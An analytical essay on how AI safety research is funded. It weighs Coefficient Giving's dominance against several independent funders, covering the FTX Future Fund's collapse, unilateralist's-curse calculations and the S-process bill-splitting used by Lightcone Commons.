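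Coefficient Giving awarded **Redwood Research** more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's work on AI control and on models that pretend to be aligned was already well known, so a smaller funder would not have needed rare expertise to see that it was good. But at over $35 million a year, Redwood would have taken more than half of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving also names Redwood and Epoch among the grantees that its staff encouraged to bring bigger plans. A group of smaller funders might not have prompted such plans, because an organisation that expects to collect $2 million from each of several donors has little reason to plan for $35 million.

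**Epoch AI, $68 million over three years.** Epoch publishes most of its research, so outsiders can judge it fairly easily. Epoch AI's *Our funding*, which covers gifts of $70,000 or more, lists about $25 million from Coefficient Giving before the first payment of the new grant in October 2026. It lists about $1.8 million from all other donors whose amounts are given. The smaller gifts often paid for something new. Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to pilot a benchmark, and Schmidt Sciences supported a pilot that sets AI models unsolved mathematical problems. Epoch AI (2026) reports raising more than $10 million in 2025, of which Coefficient Giving's listed gifts account for $8.57 million. Other donors could probably have kept a smaller Epoch going, but nothing suggests they were about to triple its capacity.

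FAR.AI, another research organisation, shows how much a group of funders may depend on its largest member. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters. Longterm Wiki (2026), which copies grant records from funders' databases, lists a $28.7 million grant to FAR.AI from Open Philanthropy in September 2025. If that total of over $30 million includes the full grant, the other supporters together provided only a small part of it.

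Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and then took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI. His institute has an initial $10 million. According to Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty members to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to work with people who build advanced AI.

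Smaller funders could plausibly have funded all of this. Macroscopic makes grants of up to $15 million, and both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had enough money. Ordinary science funders also pay for institutes where mathematics and AI meet. Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI* describes one funded by the US National Science Foundation and the Simons Foundation, although its purpose is to advance mathematics. Few of these funders would likely have approved $10 million in 12 days. Manifund can make grants within days, but much smaller ones. How much the speed mattered depends on whether Tsimerman would have gone ahead after waiting three months. As a new Fields medallist, he presumably had other offers.

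None of the four is a clear case of a grantmaker spotting a gap and recruiting a stranger to fill it. Redwood and Epoch already existed, Resolution's founders had their own plan, and it is unclear who first thought of Tsimerman's institute. The grants are better evidence for the advantages of a large budget and quick decisions than for coherence. But Muehlhauser reports strong success with active grantmaking, and some of the best examples may be private. The organisations that come out of Project Tailwind should provide a more public test.

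### Scott Alexander's objection

The blogger Scott Alexander wrote the most popular reply to Muehlhauser's post. He had gathered from an earlier discussion that grantmakers needed about six years of experience. If so, he wanted the job advertisements to say it so that thousands of capable people wouldn't apply in vain. Muehlhauser answered that some jobs require experience, but that people straight out of university often suit the generalist ones. Four such hires on his team had moved a great deal of money within 18 months. Senior managers' time limits how many beginners he can take on.

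If a new graduate can direct tens of millions of dollars, the scarce expertise must lie mostly with their supervisors. A new funder could then start with a few experienced managers, though it would have to hire them from the same small group.

Alexander was mainly puzzled about the money. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million in ways Coefficient Giving should welcome: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He offered the list without much thought, as a proof of concept. Palisade, Apollo and METR study dangerous behaviour or capabilities in AI models, and Tarbell supports journalists who cover AI. The total, $50 million, is more than the $30 million Muehlhauser gave as a likely minimum for a new grantmaker's first year.

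Alexander also pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked as an evaluator. For a month or two, the fund hires people who have been around the community for a while but may not have years of experience in AI safety. They move millions of dollars to organisations like these five on the common-sense grounds that the organisations seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works and is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the fund does more harm than good and should stop. He could not see how the fund could be doing good while Coefficient Giving was begging for grantmakers and the organisations still lacked money.

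Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good organisation might have a gap in its budget.

- It may be trying to diversify its funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- It may have uses for more money that would do some good, but less good per dollar than Coefficient Giving requires.
- Its needs may have grown soon after its last grant, and staff can't reinvestigate every grantee every few months.
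- It may be waiting in the queue for a renewal.

He said that many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recipients were earlier grantees of Coefficient Giving, which was happy to fund them generously. In some other cases he had information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have made the same decisions. He also guessed that his team's new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and active grantmaking, whereas nearly all of the fund's grants are made in response to applications.

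That last distinction resolves Alexander's dilemma for him. Judging applications from known organisations may be fairly easy while creating new organisations is hard, so the fund can do good even as Coefficient Giving runs short of staff. But it doesn't explain why the easy grants haven't been made yet. The last two reasons on the list amount to a shortage of staff for work that part-time evaluators already do. Coefficient Giving could hire such people for renewals, or give them a budget and keep its own experts for active grantmaking. Moskovitz did something similar as a donor when he gave $29 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026. Another commenter noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers to clear bottlenecks, though independent AI specialists may be hard to find.

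The required return per dollar is a better reason to hold money back, but it fits poorly with the rest of the argument. If Coefficient Giving turns down a useful grant today, it must expect a better one later. It also believes that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, so the later grant has to be a good deal better. Much of that improvement would have to come from active grantmaking by people it hasn't hired yet.

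Private information is the hardest reason to assess because outsiders can't check it. If Muehlhauser knows that some of the fund's grantees are weak or harmful, then common sense does fail in those cases. A commenter suggested that Coefficient Giving tell the fund which of his reasons applied to which application. Where confidentiality allowed it, that would let others use expert knowledge and still make the decision themselves.

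A stronger defence of experts than Muehlhauser's is that part-time evaluators may do well partly because full-time ones have already looked at the same organisations. Julia Wise, another participant, pointed out that Coefficient Giving had already funded almost all of Alexander's five organisations, most of them within the past year. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research* lists $23.6 million for MATS over two years, although the site marks the record as having failed its own source check. Nobody has seen how part-time evaluators would do in a field that full-time ones hadn't already screened. Part-time evaluators can also help full-time ones, as when Manifund's regrantors backed Timaeus years before Coefficient Giving paid for its merger into Resolution.

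### How many grantmakers there are and how much each one handles

Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient Giving's AI policy team in early 2026, estimated that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants. He spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. His estimate rose to 70 to 90 when he included programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. Dividing the year's funding by 30 to 60 gives a rough idea of how much money each full-time grantmaker handles.

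| Money to grant in one year | Per person, with 30 grantmakers | Per person, with 60 grantmakers |
|---|---|---|
| $566M (2025) | $19M | $9M |
| $1,852M (expected in 2026) | $62M | $31M |
| $5 billion (for example, $20 billion over four years) | $167M | $83M |

By these figures, Muehlhauser's $30 million for a new hire is about what the average grantmaker would have to move in 2026, even on the higher headcount. The last row shows what could happen if a modest version of his "tens of billions" arrived and nobody hired more grantmakers.

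Marcus Abramovitch, a commenter on the same post, calculated a different ratio and doubted the shortage. He extrapolated an earlier count to about 1,400 full-time AI safety workers and used a figure of 50 grantmakers, which gives 28 workers per grantmaker. If the average organisation employs ten people, each grantmaker covers about three organisations. He thought one person could handle far more, especially since many grants are renewals and many of the 1,400 work for companies or governments and don't need grants.

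A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the comparison should instead use the number of people who could be working in the field if someone funded them. Grantmakers also advise grantees on strategy and help them hire, which takes more time than just approving or rejecting applications. Abramovitch was unconvinced. He said that a field with one grantmaker for every worker would plainly have too many grantmakers, and that if money is plentiful while good projects are scarce, perhaps some grantmakers should start projects.

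Both calculations can be right, because they measure different loads. Each grantmaker seems to have a lot of money to place but few organisations to fund. The $1,852 million expected for 2026 comes to about $1.3 million for each of the 1,400 workers. Some of it will last for several years, and some will buy computing power, but it is still far more than the existing workforce needs for salaries. So more people to read applications would help only a little. The remaining shortage is of people who can turn money into new organisations, and the case for hiring grantmakers depends on how good they are at that compared with founders, incubators and research managers.

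### Expert judgement at higher speed

Buhl also asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly instead of hiring. Hazell answered that, as far as he could tell, grantmakers across the field were already less rigorous than a year earlier. Coefficient Giving's shorter investigations and single additional sign-off are consistent with this.

The pace leaves limited time for each decision. Even if all 60 people in Hazell's upper estimate had worked only on the $352 million that Coefficient Giving committed in August 2026, each would have handled nearly $6 million that month. The real figure per person must be much higher, since many of the 60 work for other funders.

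A quick decision can still be a sound one. Someone who has followed Redwood for years may need only a few days to decide on a renewal because they can draw on past investigations. Coefficient Giving says it cut steps especially for grants that were clearly above its bar. But donors have less need of an expert to recognise those grants. Expertise ought to matter most in doubtful cases, where a second approver who relies on the investigator's account adds only a weak check.

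The change also weakens the claim that grantmakers judge better as one team. A large staff can pool what its members know, but two people deciding quickly will use less of that knowledge than a longer review would. A smaller funder with two good grantmakers could work in much the same way, though it would lack the records and private information that Coefficient Giving's two grantmakers can consult if they take the time. Karnofsky's case for hits-based giving supports fast decisions by very few people, but it doesn't require all good grantmakers to work for the same funder.

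Experience has not prevented large mistakes either. One commenter said Coefficient Giving's early grant to OpenAI looks terrible in hindsight, and thought that public reflection on it would do more good than recruiting more talent. Habryka also complains that the organisation now rarely publishes write-ups that outsiders can check. A donor deciding whether to follow its advice can see which grantees have grown, but has much less evidence of how many a competent generalist would also have picked.

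## The view that several large funders are better than one

A donor who doubts that one team can judge how to spend so much money so quickly could fund a second team. Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, recommended this in July 2026. He would prefer a 2027 in which Coefficient Giving has stayed the same size and a second, equally large organisation works beside it to one in which Coefficient Giving has doubled in size. He holds this view for both AI safety and the other causes that Coefficient Giving dominates.

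An extra $1 billion could make AI safety funding much more or less concentrated, depending on who gives it. If Coefficient Giving's expected $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 doubled while every other budget stayed the same, the effective number of funders would fall from 3.0 to 2.0. If a new funder gave the extra billion instead, the number would rise to 3.8.

Lewars has a stake in the answer. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, an advisory firm whose clients, he writes in his forum profile, come "increasingly from tech and AI". He also manages a global health fund that gives about $3 million a year, and he would like it to reach $50 million to $100 million. A donor who spreads money over several funders probably needs more advice than one who gives it all to Coefficient Giving. Lewars declares the conflict and tells readers to discount what he says.

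### What a dominant funder does to its grantees

Lewars starts with organisations' dependence on a single grantmaker, whose decision, made under uncertainty, can determine whether they survive. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. So the funder can influence an organisation's choices without refusing it anything, or even knowing that the question came up.

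He also worries about blind spots. Even excellent grantmakers have biases and limited time, and he thinks several clever people will make up for each other's mistakes better in separate organisations than in the same office. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers share managers, a bar for grants and a main donor, so they are likely to make similar mistakes.

Lewars also fears a single point of failure, and he cites Warren Buffett's 2006 pledge to the Gates Foundation as a warning. Many people admired Buffett for adding his fortune to an existing foundation instead of building his own. According to Lewars, Buffett has since excluded the foundation from his legacy and, in July 2026, from his mid-year giving. Lewars doesn't claim that worries about concentration were the main reason, but the example shows that two fortunes combined under one adviser may later be separated.

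His more practical argument is that a $100 million grant and a $100,000 grant to a new project need different checks, deadlines and tolerance for failure. He doubts that one organisation can do both well. He would rather have small funders and incubators start projects, mid-sized funders help them grow, and the largest funders pay for the few that succeed. His examples of small organisations waiting too long for a decision come from global health, where many of them depend on GiveWell. AI safety already has part of this system. For example, Manifund's regrantors started Timaeus.

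Finally, Lewars compares a dominant funder to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. Such a buyer influences what sellers offer, and smaller funders often follow its assessments, so a cause or organisation it overlooks may never be considered. Defenders of concentration value this same power when they talk about coherence, because it lets a funder create organisations that fit its picture of the field. But it also lets the funder deny money to organisations that don't fit.

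### Could another funder take over?

To judge whether a field is too concentrated, Lewars asks whether another funder could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one withdrew. He doesn't think the number of funders settles the question. For many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, he thinks no other funder could take over that role.

New money has made it much easier, at least on paper, to rescue one large organisation. Redwood Research, for example, has a grant of more than $35 million a year, so a new majority funder would have to supply about $17.5 million a year. In 2025 only three other funders in Manifund's table gave that much to AI safety in total. In 2026 eight others expect to give at least that much, and $17.5 million would be 7 percent of the OpenAI Foundation's estimated budget.

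It is harder to count the funders that would be willing to replace a grantee's main funder. When Coefficient Giving drops a grantee, other funders may suspect that it knows something they don't, and the grantee could lose potential replacement funders as a result.

The field can now survive a bad decision by one grantmaker much better than it could in 2025, but it still couldn't absorb the loss of Coefficient Giving. The other twelve funders expect to give a combined $852 million in 2026, nearly all of it to projects of their own choosing. To replace Coefficient Giving's $1 billion as well, they would have to more than double their giving.

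### Coefficient Giving's own case for more funders

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving argued that AI safety needed more funders, partly for reasons unrelated to its own judgement. In policy work, a donor's identity affects what a group can achieve. A right-of-centre group benefits from donors recognised as right-of-centre, and a group working on European policy benefits from European donors. Good Ventures can't be either kind of donor, however well its advisers at Coefficient Giving choose grants. It also turns down some grants that they consider outstanding. Hiring more grantmakers at Coefficient Giving wouldn't solve either problem.

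Many of the strongest grantees also want to get less than half of their income from any single source. Each dollar from someone else therefore lets them accept about one more from Good Ventures, which acts as an informal match.

For these reasons, and because it considers the whole field underfunded, Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the last dollars Good Ventures gives, which go to the weakest grants it is willing to make. The comparison therefore doesn't imply that outside donors do better than Good Ventures on average.

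If the estimate is right, $10 million from a well-placed outside donor does as much good as $20 million to $50 million more from Good Ventures. The multiple therefore roughly measures how much good is lost when funding is concentrated. If any donor could fund any project, Good Ventures would already have funded these opportunities, and the multiple would be close to 1.

The informal match is easy to overcount. Suppose a dollar spent at some grantee does k times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar. An outside dollar pays for work worth k and brings in a second dollar, also worth k. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent that second dollar at the margin, where it was worth 1. The outside donor's real contribution is therefore

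k + (k − 1) = 2k − 1.

When the grantee is only as good as the marginal one (k = 1), the match adds nothing, although it seems to double the gift. A multiple of 2 requires a grantee 1.5 times as good as the marginal one, and a multiple of 5 requires one 3 times as good. So the top of Coefficient Giving's range is believable only if the limits on Good Ventures' share are leaving some very good organisations underfunded.

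The multiple should shrink as donors arrive, because the first of them can take the best opportunities. The growth in other funders' giving since 2025 should already have lowered it. But the effect depends on who the new donors are. Another donor from the technology industry does little for a conservative think tank that needs conservative donors, so that gap could remain while the general shortage of money eases. Good Ventures has also more than doubled its giving. If it accepted weaker grants to do so, its marginal dollar now does less good, and the multiple could rise even if other funders' dollars do no more good than before.

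Coefficient Giving published the estimate in an appeal to donors and gave no calculation. Even if the estimate is correct, it supports having more donors better than it supports having more decision-makers, because Coefficient Giving offers to choose the grants for them. According to Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, funders other than Good Ventures provided about 15 percent of the money that the organisation raised or directed in 2024, across all its causes. The case for more decision-makers has to rest instead on the mistakes that Coefficient Giving makes.

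### The slow expansion of technical funding

Coefficient Giving has admitted that it made a large mistake by funding technical AI safety research too slowly in 2024. It committed roughly $50 million to that research that year (the $168 million figure also includes security and fieldbuilding), and Berger, its chief executive, wrote that the organisation was "playing catchup". It had struggled to hire qualified senior people, and one search for an experienced technical grantmaker had failed. It was also disappointed with its past technical grants and didn't adjust quickly enough as better AI models made safety research more productive.

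A second large funder might have avoided some of this. It wouldn't have made the same disappointing grants, and it might have noticed sooner that the research had become more useful. It would have been hiring from the same small pool, though, so the staff shortage could have slowed it just as much. According to Berger, nobody inside the organisation was clearly responsible for work on protecting AI models from theft either, even though its leaders had recognised early that the work was important. An outside funder that specialised in security could have taken it on.

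Coefficient Giving wrote that it was glad a smaller funder, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been paying for some technical work independently before Coefficient Giving expanded in 2025. With about $15 million to give that year, the fund could show that the opportunities existed, but it was far too small to fund them all. This fits Lewars's view that alternatives need to be large.

Coefficient Giving also strongly favored one kind of research. An outside analysis of its technical grants in 2024 found that 68 percent of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do and how they behave. Berger's figures suggest a lower share, with benchmarks receiving roughly $25 million of roughly $50 million. The two shares are hard to compare because evaluations include more than benchmarks and the analysis may have missed grants that were not yet public.

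Neither figure proves a mistake. The American and British governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were already using some of the benchmarks, and a developer who can't detect a dangerous ability will struggle to guard against it. But at least half the money went to measuring AI systems, which left less for making them safe. Because a single funder dominated, much of the field made the same bet. If there had been several large funders, one could have made that bet while another backed different research.

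### The FTX Future Fund

The field had a second large funder once before. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched the FTX Future Fund as part of its philanthropic arm. Fortune (2022) reported that the fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year and possibly as much as $1 billion. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million across all its causes, including AI safety.

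The FTX Future Fund also worked differently from Open Philanthropy. It said its main objective for 2022 was to test new ways of giving money away. It held an open call for applications and ran a regranting programme, in which outsiders recommended grants from budgets of their own. A newcomer can evidently hand out a lot of money within months if it relies on other people's judgement. Nobody can say much about how good that judgement was, because many of the projects soon lost their funding for unrelated reasons.

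FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the staff of the FTX Future Fund resigned on 10 November. In a letter quoted in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022), they wrote that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. An unnamed source told Financial Advisor that about $90 million in promised grants would never arrive. The magazine also reported that the research organisation MITRE and the website Our World in Data had seen warning signs months earlier and had not gone ahead with the fund.

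Some people who had already received their money were little better off, because they feared that the bankruptcy would force them to repay it. Howcroft (2023), in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*, describes researchers who tried to return grants before anyone could order them to, and a Cambridge student who dropped out after an FTX grant fell through. The Logic reported that the University of Toronto was returning nearly US$500,000 after FTX's new management asked for contributions back. A funder that fails in this way can leave a grantee worse off than if it had never given anything.

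Open Philanthropy, the surviving funder, couldn't simply take over the fund's grants. It paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and movement building for what it expected to be about a month. It planned to be more selective because it had many more projects to consider and less capital, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had fallen. It promised to honour existing commitments, keep considering urgent requests, and protect its core grantees from damaging disruption. It then invited the fund's affected grantees to apply, but held them to the same rising standard as everyone else. According to Open Philanthropy, one programme paid out $753,162 to individuals who needed to change their plans; organisations received their grants separately.

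One commenter suggested asking the Future Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those. The money was gone, but the projects had already been assessed, and most of the people who had assessed them were still around. Another commenter objected that FTX's support for a project was no reason for Open Philanthropy to fund it, and preferred three-month grants to help people move on.

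Lewars cites FTX's collapse as a warning about single points of failure, and notes that FTX supplied only a small part of the field's money. But FTX was the newcomer among the funders. Adding funders makes it more likely that at least one will fail, but less likely that they all will. If each has a 5 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, three independent funders have a 14 percent chance of at least one collapse, but almost no chance of all three collapsing. In 2022 the field kept its largest funder, and most of its organisations could keep working.

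That protection weakens when the funders' fortunes rise and fall together, as they did in 2022. This could happen again if, as Lewars hopes, the co-founders of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, set up foundations to rival Coefficient Giving. A crash in AI shares would hit all of them at once, so the field would still be exposed to one industry despite having several independent decision-makers.

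### The unilateralist's curse in numbers

More funders also strengthen the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic funder decides. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give it a simple model. Each agent estimates the value of a project with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the project is in fact harmful and each agent has a probability p of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one of N agents does so is

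1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose each funder wrongly approves a harmful project with probability 0.1. With three funders, the chance that all of them refuse it is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729, so the chance that someone funds it is about 27 percent. Having several funders also helps good projects, because a good project goes unfunded only if every funder rejects it. If each funder wrongly rejects a good project with probability 0.4, the chance that all three reject it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4 percent.

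| Number of funders | Chance that someone funds the harmful project | Chance that nobody funds the good project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 3 | 27% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 41% | 1% |
| 15 | 79% | Almost zero |

The error rates are only illustrations, but the pattern holds for other rates too. The first few extra funders support many good projects that would otherwise go unfunded. After that, few good projects are left without funding, while each new funder still raises the chance that a harmful one is funded.

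Going from one funder to three cuts the share of good projects that go unfunded by 34 percentage points and raises the share of harmful ones that get funded by 17. That is worth doing unless the harmful proposals would together do about twice as much damage as the good ones would do good. Going from three funders to five saves another 5 points of good projects but funds another 14 points of harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if the possible damage is less than about two-fifths of the possible benefit. Going from five to fifteen funds more harmful projects and saves almost no more good ones. Fifteen funders who never spoke to each other would therefore be a bad arrangement, though Lewars expects fewer than fifteen serious rivals to Coefficient Giving and finds that reassuring.

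The calculation assumes that any of the funders could pay for the project alone. Almost any funder could pay for a small publicity campaign, while only a few could have paid for Resolution. The curse is therefore strongest for cheap projects that can do a lot of damage.

It also assumes that funders make their mistakes independently. If all five funders always reached the same verdict, they would act like a single funder, funding 10 percent of harmful projects and losing 40 percent of good ones. If they instead shared a verdict on half of all projects, perhaps because they asked the same adviser, and judged the other half independently, they would fund 25 percent of harmful projects and lose 21 percent of good ones. The more verdicts the funders share, the fewer harmful projects they add and the fewer good ones they rescue. Someone who thinks that new funders will just copy Coefficient Giving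 therefore can't also claim that they make the curse much worse, and Lewars can't count on them to rescue many good projects if they all hire from the same circle. How independent the new funders are is a separate factual question.

Agreement between funders can therefore mislead. A commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* imagined a population in which 90 percent of people get their opinions from one guru. Acting with the majority would look cautious and multilateral but would mean trusting one person. Similarly, a project rejected by nine funders who all follow one adviser may have had only one real review.

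### How far conferring helps

Lewars replies that a handful of funders who compare notes are barely unilateralists. He adds that none of the remedies in the original paper puts a single decision-maker in charge, which isn't quite right. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse would disappear if everyone let the tallest person decide. Replacing height with endowment size gives the argument for letting Coefficient Giving decide. But they use the rule mainly as an illustration. They doubt that people would accept it, and note that it doesn't protect against the tallest person's own biases.

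Their more serious proposals begin with sharing evidence and reasons. Funders could do this fairly easily, since there are few of them and most know who the others are. But Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after a full discussion, and that some information is dangerous to share. Funders also hold information about applicants in confidence.

Funders can reduce the curse without talking to each other if each allows for the chance that it is the most optimistic. In the paper's model, each funder should set a higher bar for approval the more funders there are. The bar should rise by about half the typical size of an error with two funders, and by the full size with four. If a project's true value is below zero by the size of a typical error, a lone funder using the ordinary bar approves it 16 percent of the time, while the chance that at least one of four funders using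 the higher bar approves it is 9 percent. If the value is above zero by the same amount, the lone funder rejects the project 16 percent of the time, and all four cautious funders reject it only 6 percent of the time. Four independent assessments provide more information than one, so careful funders can both approve fewer bad projects and miss fewer good ones. But each has to know roughly how many others could fund the project, and the gain disappears if one of them keeps the ordinary bar and is often wrong.

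If the agents still disagree, Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing institutions, holding a majority vote or, when communication is impossible, imagining how a vote would go. They sum up this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". For five independent funders with the same error rates as before, different rules give very different results.

| Rule | Harmful project funded | Good project lost |
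|---|---|---|
| One funder decides for everyone | 10% | 40% |
| Any one of the five may fund | 41% | 1% |
| At least two of the five must approve | 8% | 9% |
| At least three of the five must approve | 1% | 32% |
| All five must approve | Almost never | 92% |

On these figures, if a funder pays for a risky project only when at least one other funder also approves, the group funds fewer harmful projects than a single funder would and misses far fewer good ones. Lewars's reply is strong if the funders consult each other in roughly this way.

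The case for several funders is much weaker if conferring gives each of them a veto. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, since the most pessimistic member now decides. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. Funders who discuss applications informally could end up with such a rule without choosing it, because few people want to fund a project that a respected colleague has called harmful.

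Discussion can also destroy the independence that makes several funders useful. If the most confident person speaks first and persuades the other four, the group has in effect made one judgement instead of five, which puts it back in the table's top row. Another commenter on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* offered the rule "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally". For funders, that would mean reaching and recording a view before hearing anyone else's.

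Nothing forces a funder to respect the result, either. Bostrom and colleagues describe five nations that plan to vote on a geoengineering project, one of which wants a vote but intends to go ahead whatever the outcome. They suggest that the other four might reasonably exclude it from the vote, but excluding a rich funder wouldn't stop it from making grants. Voluntary restraint can work, though. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different sources, and the moratorium lasted until a conference the next year agreed on safety guidelines.

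*The Unilateralist's Curse*, the paper's 2013 working version, warns that better coordination makes powerful groups more powerful, a concern the published version leaves out. Its example is a cartel of mafia bosses, who do less damage to society when they struggle to cooperate. Funders with good intentions could still become a cartel to an applicant. If an organisation offended one of them, all five might hear about it, and the organisation would then face the dependence that Lewars wants to end.

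*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* mainly argues that society already discourages people from acting alone, by punishing dissenters or denying them money and promotion, and that a rule of conformity would slow progress further. It cites Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman among people who did great good by defying those around them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that conformity might not have improved history overall, but suspect that people remember the successful rebels better than the harmful ones.

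Funders may also disagree because their values differ. The unilateralist's curse concerns honest mistakes about what serves a shared goal. When a conservative donor supports a policy group that a progressive donor dislikes, neither has necessarily made a mistake, and a vote would only show which side had more funders. Coefficient Giving wants outside donors partly because they will pay for things that Good Ventures won't. A general duty to consult other funders and comply with their judgment would undo that benefit.

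So funders need a way to tell which grants deserve a second opinion. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, argues that a researcher who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where no such safeguards exist, as with rare disasters, weak regulation and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. But individual AI safety grants vary in risk. A dull theoretical paper will mostly be ignored, so one funder can safely support it alone. A publicity campaign that turns a government against AI safety, or published research that helps people misuse AI, may be impossible to take back, so a funder should want at least one other to agree before it pays for work with such risks.

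## The view that funders can coordinate without a central decision-maker

The more funders a field has, the more each needs to know what the others are about to do. Three or four funders can find this out by talking to each other, but dozens can't. Some people who build tools for donors think a shared procedure could let many funders avoid gaps and duplicate grants without anyone deciding for all of them.

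Their main example is Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026. It runs on the S-process, which he, Andrew Critch and others developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, funders choose which evaluators to trust, and software divides the cost of the grants among the funders. If this works with many funders, the field no longer needs a dominant one to prevent double funding. It is less clear whether the field could also do without one for creating organisations or turning down harmful projects.

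### Why each funder waits for the other

Suppose each of two funders thinks a $100,000 project would do as much good as $150,000 of its ordinary grants. A funder that pays for the project comes out $50,000 ahead, but if the other funder pays, it gets the full $150,000 of benefit and keeps its own money for something else. Each therefore wants the project to go ahead but would prefer that the other pay.

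A funder does better by waiting if it puts the chance of the other one paying above one in three, because a one-third chance of getting $150,000 in value for free is worth $50,000, the same as it would gain by paying the $100,000 itself. If the funders are alike and don't know each other's plans, one stable outcome is that each pays with a probability of one third. Neither then pays 44 percent of the time, and both pay 11 percent of the time, which wastes the second $100,000. If they split the cost instead, each comes out $100,000 ahead. Karnofsky's advice to hesitate over a project that might suit another funder therefore makes sense for a single funder but is harmful if every funder follows it.

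A dominant funder can solve part of this problem by making clear what it will pay for. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a critique by an evaluator in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, explains that Good Ventures is often happy for more flexible donors to skip the organisations it fully funds and support good projects that it won't fund. But the writer thought the other evaluators gave this too little attention.

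### How the S-process divides the bill

Each evaluator first works out how to divide any given sum among the projects. Suppose an evaluator thinks that each of the first 100,000 dollars given to project Alpha does 10 points of good, and each of the next 100,000 does 5. The figures for project Beta are 8 and 4. With $250,000 to give, the evaluator would put the first $100,000 into Alpha, the next $100,000 into Beta, and the last $50,000 into Alpha. Each dollar goes where the evaluator thinks it would do the most good, so even the best project stops receiving money once its most valuable needs are met.

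A funder can rank projects in the same way, or rank evaluators instead. It might send its money through one evaluator until that evaluator's remaining recommendations look no better than a second evaluator's, and then use both. Evaluators on Lightcone Commons can be funds and research groups as well as individuals, and Habryka told Chen that the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds have included an AI evaluator and another that averages everyone's values.

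When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose funder A has $3 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while funder B has $1 million and would give it up to $150,000. Both want to pay for the first $100,000, so A pays $75,000 and B pays $25,000. Only B wants to pay for the next $50,000, so B pays all of it.

| What happens | A pays | B pays | Project receives |
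|---|---|---|---|
| A pays first, then B adds to it | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| B pays first | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Both pay without knowing about each other | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| They split the bill by budget | $75,000 | $75,000 | $150,000 |

Money that a funder saves by splitting a bill goes to the next items in its ranking. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) therefore asks evaluators to rank projects well beyond the amount they expect to direct. The software can also recalculate everything when a budget changes. If B's budget rose to $3 million, the two funders would split the first $100,000 equally and B's total would rise to $100,000, without negotiation.

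Funders decide last, and before committing any money they can read the applications and most of the evaluations and simulate where their money would go. Whenever one funder changes its budget or ranking, the others can respond. The round ends only when every funder has approved its own final list. Funders then have two months to send the money, and Habryka will bar anyone who misses this deadline from later rounds.

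### Room for gaming

Splitting the bill reduces the temptation to wait but doesn't remove it. If A is confident that B will fund the project anyway, A can leave it out of its ranking. B then pays the whole $150,000, and A has $75,000 more for other projects. A could also declare a budget of $1 million and give away its other $2 million elsewhere. The two funders would then split the first $100,000 equally, saving A $25,000.

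Evaluators face the same temptation, because an evaluator who leaves a popular project to the others can direct more money to personal favourites. Habryka told Chen that funders should respond by moving last and checking whether anyone is doing this. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, agrees that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks they can't do it without being obvious. He has been an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund four times, and credits it with shutting out people who try.

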